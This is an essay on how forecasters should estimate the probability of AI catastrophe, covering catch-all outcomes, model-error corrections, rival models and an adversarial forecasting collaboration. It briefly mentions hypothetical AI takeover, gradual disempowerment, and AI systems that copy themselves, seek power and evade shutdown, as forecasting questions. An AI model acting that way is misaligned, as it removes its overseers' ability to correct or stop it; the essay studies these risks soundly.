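Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to catastrophe through human misuse of AI, 2% to an AI takeover and 95% to no catastrophe. They then read *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which describes how people could permanently lose control without an attack or a sudden takeover. Governments and companies would have less and less reason to serve people as AI replaces human workers, human-made culture and the influence of voters. Paul Christiano described something similar in 2019, so we have to assume the forecaster missed that too. After reading the paper, the forecaster gives this outcome a 4% chance.

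The table shows the results of taking the 4% from "no catastrophe", from all the old outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, or from a 5% catch-all for other kinds of catastrophe that the forecaster had included from the start.

| Outcome | Original list | 4% from "no catastrophe" | 4% from all in proportion | Original list with catch-all | 4% from catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3% | 3% | 2.88% | 3% | 3% |
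| Takeover | 2% | 2% | 1.92% | 2% | 2% |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not listed | 4% | 4% | Not listed | 4% |
| Another kind of catastrophe | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | 5% | 1% |
| No catastrophe | 95% | 91% | 91.2% | 90% | 90% |
| **Any catastrophe** | **5%** | **9%** | **8.8%** | **10%** | **10%** |

Reading one paper nearly doubles the forecaster's p(doom) if they have no catch-all. With one, the total stays the same, because they had already allowed for a catastrophe they couldn't describe, but the catch-all falls to 1%. Having just discovered that they missed a major route, the forecaster may reasonably suspect that they have missed others. If they put the catch-all back to 5%, the total rises to about 14%.

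As Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, the rule does not fully determine the new distribution. It fixes the ratios between the probabilities of the old outcomes but leaves the probability of the new one open, so the forecaster's 4% does not follow from the rule.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that even the ratios should sometimes change. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), they describe a person who sees their partner go into a friend's house after claiming to be working late, and suspects an affair. Someone then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. The person had not thought of this, and it should make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Similarly, a forecaster who learns how AI could gain control gradually may decide that AI would have less need to seize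 control by force, and so lower the probability of takeover relative to that of misuse.

Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to pairs of outcomes whose relative probability the new possibility doesn't affect. The ratio between A and B stays fixed if both are incompatible with the new possibility, or if supposing the new possibility true wouldn't change it.

Mahtani argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) that no restriction of this kind will work. In one of her examples, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. Before that, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both had a probability of 50%. If their ratio can't change, they must remain equal, which leaves nothing for the other tenant.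 The restricted rule avoids this result because it lets you give 45% each to Bob and the landlord and 10% to the other tenant, which seems sensible.

Her other example has the same structure. You are about to see a fair coin tossed and believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule would let you give 45% each to heads and the lion and 10% to Stonehenge, which makes tails more likely than heads. That is wrong, because learning about the pictures on coins shouldn't change the chance of heads. The right response is to take Stonehenge's share entirely from the lion. Mahtani concludes that the structure the examples share can't determine which ratios to keep.

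The AI example has the same form. Before reading about gradual disempowerment, the forecaster gave 95% to both "neither misuse nor takeover" and "no catastrophe". Gradual disempowerment fits the first description but not the second, so the ratio of their probabilities has to change. If the forecaster originally estimated the chance of misuse and takeover and gave the remainder to "no catastrophe", the case is like the coin, and the new outcome's probability should come out of the 95%. If they weighed all three outcomes separately, it is more like the shower, and all three probabilities should shrink. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani that people should settle how their list of possibilities has changed before they ask how to spread their beliefs over it. That would help the forecaster decide which case they are in. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and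 Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, also loosened the original rule to allow for discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

There is still no agreed rule, and Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on credences, writes that his field lacks a satisfactory account of awareness growth. But the choice of rule may not matter much for p(doom). In the table, changing the rule changes the total by only 0.2 percentage points, while changing the probability given to the new outcome changes it by about 4.

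Mahtani's own explanation offers some support for catch-alls. She thinks people often have attitudes to possibilities that have never crossed their minds, and that these attitudes show in how surprised they would be. Someone visiting a friend in a large shared house for the first time would hardly be surprised to meet a tenant they hadn't known about, but a close friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished. A forecaster can likewise ask how surprised they would be if AI caused a catastrophe by a route they had never heard of. Most would presumably be less surprised by that than by a lottery win, so they should not give it 0%. Mahtani doesn't claim that this works for radically new concepts, and the worst surprises may involve those.

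### The fault-tree experiment

People tend to give the catch-all category too little probability. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed students a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Students who saw this version attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems".

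Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism. The students with the full diagram had given those three branches a total of 39%. If the second group had allowed for what was missing, they would have given "all other problems" about 46.8%, but they gave it 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but still raised the figure only about half as much as they should have.

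The experiment shows that people's answers depend on the list in front of them. It doesn't show which answers were accurate, because Fischhoff and colleagues did not compare them with records of real breakdowns. The obvious explanation for the effect is that people don't think of causes that aren't listed. Another is that they trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested both explanations and a third, that people were unsure where one branch ended and another began. They found that failing to think of missing causes was the most widespread problem.

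This suggests that a forecaster who adds up a short list of routes, with a small allowance for the rest, will set p(doom) too low. But Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches, so a long, detailed list of AI disasters could make p(doom) too high. And Hubinger's "more than 10%" may not come from a list, in which case the experiment is no particular reason to raise it.

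### Estimating what has not been seen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the probability of something they have never seen or described. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is N₁/N, where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once.

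Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 30 species appear only once among them. The estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 30/1,000, or 3%. This is because any of the 1,000 could have been caught last, and it would have belonged to a new species only if it was the only one of its species in the catch, which is true of 30 of them.

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to a similar situation, in which a person keeps drawing objects and some are of kinds they have never seen. To set the probability of a catch-all with the Good–Turing method, a forecaster needs many observations from a source that stays roughly the same. No AI catastrophes have been observed, so N and N₁ are both zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Smaller AI incidents are plentiful, and the method could estimate the chance that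 the next one will be of a new kind, though new AI systems keep changing the source. But a forecaster could not learn from that estimate whether the new kind of incident would be catastrophic.

A forecaster might count imagined catastrophes instead. If 50 experts each named one route to catastrophe, and 10 of the routes came up only once, the method would put the chance that the next expert names a new route at 10/50, or 20%. This would be a useful sign that the list is incomplete. But it measures how much experts' ideas vary, and a route that only one expert mentions may be almost impossible. The experts have also read one another's work, so they could all name the same few routes and miss the same one.

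### How far unknown outcomes widen an estimate

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a probability u that the future will turn out in some way that nobody has described. If it turns out in one of the described ways, the chance of catastrophe is p. If a share f of the undescribed outcomes, weighted by probability, are catastrophes, the total chance of catastrophe is

(1 − u)p + uf.

Since f is between 0 and 1, the total must be between (1 − u)p and (1 − u)p + u. Unknown outcomes therefore turn a single estimate into a range exactly u wide. If u is 10%, an estimate of 5% becomes a range from 4.5% to 14.5%, and an estimate of 90% becomes a range from 81% to 91%. Most of the widening is upward for the low estimate and downward for the high one, because a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%.

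Unknown outcomes therefore raise the estimate if f is greater than p and lower it if f is less than p. Researchers have spent years looking for ways AI could go wrong, and perhaps less time on the many undramatic ways it could go well, so the undescribed outcomes may be mostly harmless, which would make f low. But a system much more intelligent than people could presumably find ways of doing harm that people would not, which would make f higher.

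The effect is clearest for extreme estimates. If u is 10% and one in a hundred undescribed outcomes is catastrophic, someone who gives catastrophe a 0.01% chance on the described outcomes has to raise the total to about 0.11%. By the same arithmetic, Yampolskiy's 0.01% chance of survival would rise to about 0.11% if one in a hundred were survivable. The argument helps much less with estimates in the middle of the scale. With u at 10%, an estimate of 2% becomes a range from 1.8% to 11.8%, which is too wide to separate 2% from 10%. A forecaster whose estimate already allows for unknown outcomes should not widen it again.

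Choosing u still takes judgement, and the record of failures that engineers left out of their safety analyses is one of the few things that could inform it. But the possibility of unknown outcomes doesn't show that p(doom) could be anything from 0% to 100%. That conclusion requires u to be close to 100%, so a critic who draws it must predict with near certainty that the future of AI will match nothing anyone has described, whether misuse, takeover, gradual disempowerment or an ordinary future in which people stay in control.

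## The chance that the model itself is wrong

A forecaster can also give an outcome on the list the wrong probability because of a mistake in reasoning. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes an example from particle physics. In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, a collider then under construction could make one.

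### A formula for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a way to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the argument behind an estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

People want to know P(X), the probability of the catastrophe. An expert's calculation provides only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, P(¬A) is the chance that it is flawed, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the essayist Alexander (2010) likewise distinguishes the confidence an argument supports from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the chance that the argument is mistaken.

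Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw.

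Suppose a forecaster has an argument that the chance of AI catastrophe is 90%. They think there is a 50% chance that the argument is sound, and that the risk is 2% if it is not. Their overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 46%, about half the argument's figure.

Allowing for model error, like allowing for undescribed outcomes, usually raises tiny estimates and lowers very high ones. Ord and colleagues accept that the correction can go either way, and say they discuss only the upward one because they are examining arguments that a disaster is very unlikely.

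*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so the upward correction applies mainly to people who think they can rule a catastrophe out. For example, if an argument that AI catastrophe is impossible has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%.

### How often arguments fail

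To estimate P(¬A) roughly, Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientists make mistakes. Journals in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

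They also divided the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate (T is the claim that it is adequate), the model may apply the theory badly (M is the claim that it applies it well enough), or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations (C is the claim that nobody did). If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

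Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the explosion yielded 15 megatons when they had expected at most 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

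The best evidence Ord and colleagues found on how often people make calculation errors came from hospitals, where staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. They assume risk analysts do better, and suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

These rates are a poor guide to arguments about AI, which usually contain little arithmetic and rest on theories that nobody has tested on superhuman systems. Most of the chance of failure must lie in P(T) and P(M|T), and a retraction rate in biomedicine is hardly evidence about either. But arguments about AI are unlikely to be more reliable than published medical research, so a 0.1% chance of error is probably far too low for them. The 50% in the second example is a judgement not based on data, but it is easier to defend than 0.1%.

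### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the rest of the planet into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars, and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

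The argument had a flaw, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. All observers live on planets that have survived, so people would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common in the universe. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

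The safety case for the larger collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, changed more often. According to Johnson, a 2003 CERN report concluded that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether it occurs, and CERN commissioned new work.

The resulting 2008 paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, gave several layers of argument that the collider was safe. The first was that any black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and since charged black holes made by cosmic rays do no harm, the collider's would be harmless too. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers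 can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer is needed only if the ones before it fail.

Ord and colleagues still thought it was not enough. If a collider disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They write that hardly anyone has an idea what P(X|¬A) is, so they would not assume such a low value without a further argument.

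Johnson goes further and calls a very low calculated probability virtually meaningless when the chance of an error in deriving it is much larger. This overstates the problem, because a disaster can still be very unlikely when the argument for safety is wrong. With a 0.3% chance of error, the possible flaw adds more than 2 in a billion to the risk only if P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, is above about 1 in 1.5 million. Scientists abandoned or repaired several of the collider arguments, and each time they found another way to argue that the colliders were safe. Johnson suspects that they were looking for that conclusion, and he quotes a CERN theorist who called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". But the repeated repairs would also be unsurprising if the colliders were safe for many independent reasons. The colliders have run for years without disaster, but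 they would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

Some people worried that this reasoning would forbid every action, because nobody can prove beyond all possibility of error that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works only where nobody has a plausible account of how the harm would happen, and people have proposed several such accounts for AI.

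### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Bostrom writes that people's final probability for a risk must account for the unreliability of their first assessment. He adds that "this factor often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks", especially those involving new technology or complex social dynamics. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote this remark and call it reasonable. But they conclude that forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice can only guess, because no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were.

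The premise is true. Ord and colleagues agree in a footnote that allowing for a flaw in one argument requires a further, higher-level argument. But people can make such an argument by looking at how often similar arguments have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody knows which arguments count as similar, which is the reference class problem again. That is a good reason to distrust any precise value of P(¬A).

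A model cannot be used to estimate its own chance of being wrong, but this is a fairly weak reason to call its result a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of asteroid risk, though asteroid models have the same limitation. The difference must be that astronomers' models are much less likely to be wrong. That is a judgement about P(¬A), the chance that a model is wrong, and they say such a judgement cannot come from a model.

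A rough estimate of P(¬A) can still limit the answer. If the forecaster with the 90% argument gives that argument a 30% to 70% chance of being sound, the total is between 28% and 64%. That range is wide, but it excludes both 1% and 90%. For the safety report, letting the chance of a flaw vary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 gives totals from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. All of these are at least a hundred times the original one in a billion, so allowing for model error discredits that particular figure.

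A commenter on a Cosmos Institute article argued that a model's estimate is still the best guess if we don't know whether it is too high or too low. This is reasonable for an estimate of 40%, but it fails for one in a billion, because that estimate could be far too low and can't be too high by more than one in a billion.

### Doubts about doubts

The higher-level argument may be flawed too, and so may any argument about how reliable it is. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that if we keep doubting our own judgement in this way, we will have no confidence left. Peijnenburg and Atkinson note that Savage, whose theorem supports the betting argument for credences, raised a version of this worry.

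Ord and colleagues consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is, and that safety reports should be taken at face value, then the report's estimate of one in a billion gets a weight of 90% and their corrected estimate of one in a million gets 10%. The combined estimate is about one in 10 million, so even severe doubt about their method leaves it about a hundred times higher than the report's.

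Further layers of doubt need not change the total much. In the 90% example, the total is 2% if the argument is certainly flawed and 90% if it is certainly sound. Suppose the forecaster would give the argument a 60% chance of being sound if their judgement of arguments is reliable, and 40% if it isn't. Then the total must be between 37% and 55%, however unsure they are about their judgement. If they use the same two figures for the chance that their judgement is reliable, the range shrinks to between 44% and 48%. With more layers like these, the total approaches 46%.

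Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) prove in *Fading Foundations* that in the great majority of such regresses, as in this example, doubts matter less and less the more remote they are. An endless series of doubts is therefore compatible with a definite probability. But the example works only because the 60% and 40% are fixed, and a critic can ask where they came from. The mathematics does not show that anyone has good grounds for a particular number.

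Total uncertainty can also grow with each layer of doubt. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, start with a bell-shaped distribution whose spread is uncertain by some proportion ε, add the same proportional uncertainty about that uncertainty, and continue for n layers. This multiplies the variance, a measure of spread, by (1 + ε²)ⁿ. With ε at 20%, the variance is 2.7 times as large after 25 layers and about 50 times as large after 100, and it keeps growing without limit. If each layer's error is instead only 90% as large as the last, the variance never rises by more than 23%. Their result concerns quantities such as losses, which can be arbitrarily large, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

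They see no problem with ignoring the higher layers when a method has a good track record. Otherwise, they say, analysts should declare that stopping is a subjective choice. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) denies that reason obliges anyone to keep adding layers. For AI, a forecaster could reasonably stop after one or two layers if they have no specific reason to think the next would change the answer, but they would have to admit that this is a judgement.

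### The risk if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues call P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, the hardest term to estimate. Forecasters have to base it on their other beliefs. An argument that AI will seize control by force might fail because safe training turns out to be easy, which would leave little risk, or because people would hand over control without a fight, which would leave a high risk.

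One possible source for P(X|¬A), the chance of extinction if the argument is unsound, is the set of reference classes that Freitas-Groff collected. These gave a chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. They don't assume that any particular argument has failed, so they are only a rough substitute. Suppose someone has an argument for a 90% chance of extinction by that date and gives it a 50% chance of being sound. Using Freitas-Groff's range, their overall estimate is between 45% and 53%. If the argument were for a 0.1% chance instead, the estimate would be between 0.055% and 8.4%. P(X|¬A) therefore matters much more to people who think the risk is low than to people who think it is high, whose estimates depend mainly on how far they trust their argument.

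Modesty can also easily lead a forecaster to set P(X|¬A) too high. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, and answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Not knowing how likely something is does not make it likely, so a forecaster who assigns a 5% risk whenever an argument fails will greatly exaggerate many dangers.

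The form of the question may matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure of an answer to drift towards whatever numbers they have just had in mind. Someone who is 50% confident in an argument for zero risk, and who uses these medians for P(X|¬A), would get a total risk of 1% from the first survey and 1 in 60 million from the second. The formula can't correct for bias in the numbers that go into it.

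A second argument can make it less likely that everything a forecaster relies on is flawed, but only if its errors are independent of the first one's. When two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if any flaw would come from an assumption they share. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's offhand 5% can spread until a whole community regards it as the moderate position. Agreement among people who have read one another's estimates is therefore weak evidence that the arguments behind them are sound.

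## Rival models that fit the same evidence

Two people can have models of AI that both fit the evidence so far and still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. More evidence would help if the models predicted different things, but their predictions might be identical until the catastrophe happens or fails to happen. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is why nobody can settle on one number for p(doom).

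The post calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it given the available evidence. Its example is the chance that a large asteroid hits Earth. Astronomers may start with different guesses, but they use the same laws of motion and keep getting new measurements of the asteroid's position, so they end up with nearly the same answer even if they have never seen such an impact. The post's objection to AI probabilities therefore doesn't rest on lack of precedent alone. It doesn't rest on the limits of human forecasters either, because the author assumes an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

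### The argument in odds

Suppose there are only two models of AI. On the high-risk model the chance of catastrophe is 80%, and on the low-risk model it is 1%. Anna is 90% confident in the high-risk model, which makes her p(doom) about 72%. Ben is only 1% confident in that model, so his p(doom) is about 1.8%.

Anna starts with odds of 9 to 1 on the high-risk model, and Ben starts with odds of 1 to 99. When they get new evidence, each should multiply their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence under the high-risk model divided by its probability under the low-risk model.

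| Evidence | Anna's confidence in the high-risk model | Ben's confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of 1 | 90% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of 10 | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Three independent observations, each with a ratio of 10 | 99.99% | 91% |
| Likelihood ratio of 1/10 | 47% | 0.1% |

If both models predict the same history, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand observations would leave Anna at 90% and Ben at 1%. The post calls this evidential screening. But three observations that are each ten times as likely under the high-risk model would take Ben from 1% to 91%. The evidence doesn't have to be overwhelming, as long as the two models give it different probabilities.

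### Partial identification

The post describes Anna and Ben's situation with a term from econometrics, partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range. Charles Manski, the economist who developed this idea, often applied it to missing data. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and 40% of those say yes, which is 32% of the whole sample. The people who didn't answer might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share is between 32% and 52%. A survey ten times as large would not narrow the range if a fifth of the people still didn't answer.

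In the same way, if no evidence can separate the two models, the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 1% to 80%. Anna and Ben choose different points in that range only because they started with different priors.

The post also gives an account of where such priors come from. On this account, an ideal reasoner gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, and measures a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Each extra bit halves the weight. But the length depends on the programming language, and the post compares people's worldviews to different languages. Its examples are Nick Bostrom, who has compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about a cult that welcomes an approaching asteroid. A disaster caused by an AI system with the wrong goals might be much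 easier to express in Yudkowsky's language than in Bostrom's. The post stresses that these are illustrations, not accounts of what either man believes.

A theorem limits how far such priors can differ. If translating between the languages takes few bits, the two reasoners' odds must be fairly close. Anna's odds are 891 times Ben's, a difference of slightly less than ten bits. But the limit doesn't exclude much, since even 20 bits would let their odds differ by a factor of about a million.

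### When one observation moves people in opposite directions

People may also disagree about what an observation means. The post gives a hypothetical example in which a company's new AI system finds many zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that nobody knew about. One person concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it, and raises their estimate of the risk. Another lowers their estimate because they expect the discovery to frighten governments into regulating AI in time.

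Anna and Ben can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about how likely the discovery was on one model relative to the other. If Anna thinks it was twice as likely on the high-risk model as on the other, her 90% rises to 95%. If Ben thinks it was half as likely, his 1% falls to 0.5%.

The post treats the gap between two such people as a random walk. Suppose the gap starts at ten bits and each observation widens or narrows it by one bit. If 40% of observations widen it, the gap will take 50 observations on average to close. If 49% do, it will take 500 on average. If more than half do, the gap will tend to grow forever.

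This claim differs from evidential screening and is hard to reconcile with it. If the discovery changes Anna's and Ben's views at all, neither thinks the models predict it equally well. They then have relevant evidence but disagree about how to read it, and people can sometimes resolve that kind of disagreement by arguing about the details.

### Permanent loss

The post also discusses the definition of existential catastrophe, which many writers take to be the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A loss is permanent if humanity never recovers from it, and no finite stretch of history can verify this, because recovery could still come later. A computer program that simulates possible futures and labels each one "catastrophe" or "not catastrophe" has the same problem. It must choose each label after simulating a finite stretch of time, so any rule it uses will mislabel some futures.

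The post proves this on the assumption that some futures are catastrophes, some are not, and no finite beginning of a future determines whether it is one. It also proves that the error has a minimum above zero, and that each bit added to the program can at most halve that minimum. But the minimum may still be tiny, and the proof doesn't show that a sensible definition would mislabel many futures.

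People can also calculate some probabilities of this kind. If someone tosses a coin forever and each toss has a 60% chance of landing heads, then with probability 1 there will be a time after which heads always outnumber tails, though no number of tosses could verify that this time had come. The author replies that a realistic model of the future would be too complicated to solve this way, and that people would have to simulate it.

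The difficulty matters for the AI Impacts survey, which asked about permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. It doesn't arise for questions about extinction by 2100, or about the death of a tenth of humanity within five years.

### What the argument assumes

If the evidence can't distinguish between the models, the gap between Anna's and Ben's p(doom) follows arithmetically from their priors. It equals the difference in their confidence in the high-risk model (89 percentage points) multiplied by the difference between the models' risks (79 points), or about 70 points. The main theorem in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* extends this result to groups of models.

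But the post defines evidential screening and then assumes, without proof, that AI is a case of it, meaning that the evidence about AI fails to separate the models. It also assumes that switching frameworks reverses which futures are simple, and it qualifies its examples with "perhaps".

The assumption that the rival models make the same predictions is clearly false over long periods. The author writes that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. But if advanced AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the probability of a thousand safe years would be about 1 in 600 million. After that long, only a high-risk model that didn't specify when the catastrophe would happen could still be plausible. Such evidence would come too late for anyone who has to decide before the danger arrives, so the assumption that matters is that the models agree about the next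 few years.

A commenter on the post disputed that assumption. Intelligent aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit, the commenter argued, could still use physics to work out what would happen if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. People can likewise learn a great deal about AI risk from what they already know about algorithms, economics and politics, and both sides of the debate routinely argue from such facts. In the commenter's view, an ideal reasoner who followed these arguments patiently enough would reach an answer.

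The author replied that the aliens would agree about how meteors behave, while people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. A large body of evidence doesn't help if both models predict it equally well. The author conceded that rival frameworks predict some facts with different accuracy, but said that successful models are modular, so people can repair the part that covers today's algorithms and politics without changing the part about catastrophe. After that repair, both models fit the record equally well and the likelihood ratio is 1 again.

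People do repair their models like this, but a repair shouldn't erase the evidence against the original model. Suppose an event happens that Anna's high-risk model gave a 50% chance and Ben's low-risk model gave 5%. Ben can add a clause that explains the event, and his new model will fit the past as well as Anna's. The event still favors Anna's model over Ben's original one by ten to one, because he added the clause only afterwards. So the argument depends on the factual question of whether people with high and low estimates of the risk expect different things to happen soon.

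### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute put this question to both sides in April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

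A group of sceptics and a group of people concerned about AI risk estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe was defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political response to AI as the reason. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

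The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. Their forecasts on some of these questions differed widely.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| A developer disables or destroys an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% |
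| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |

These forecasts are strong evidence against the idea that the two sides predict the same near future. The concerned group's probability that evaluators will reach the conclusion in the top row is 25 times the sceptics'. An observer who initially thought the two views equally plausible would have to give the concerned view 96% if evaluators reach that conclusion, and 43% if they don't.

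But a group could be right about AI in 2030 and wrong about catastrophe by 2100, as the post's point about modular models implies. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also asked participants how each event would change their estimates of the risk. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The sceptic's change implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, and it would reduce the concerned group's odds of catastrophe from about 333 times the sceptics' to about 33 times.

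The report's summary is less encouraging. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer to this question would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%, averaged over both possible answers. This was one of the best questions anyone found. The figure is so small partly because the participants thought a "yes" unlikely, and partly because their estimates had to be consistent. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to raising that estimate to 1% later, because their average future estimate would then be higher than their present one. The 5% measures how much the participants expected one answer to change their minds, and a surprising answer could change them much more. Nobody asked how several surprises together would affect them.

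Participants in the collaboration also interpreted the same hypothetical event in opposite ways. They considered how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said their estimate would rise, eight said it would fall and four said it would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

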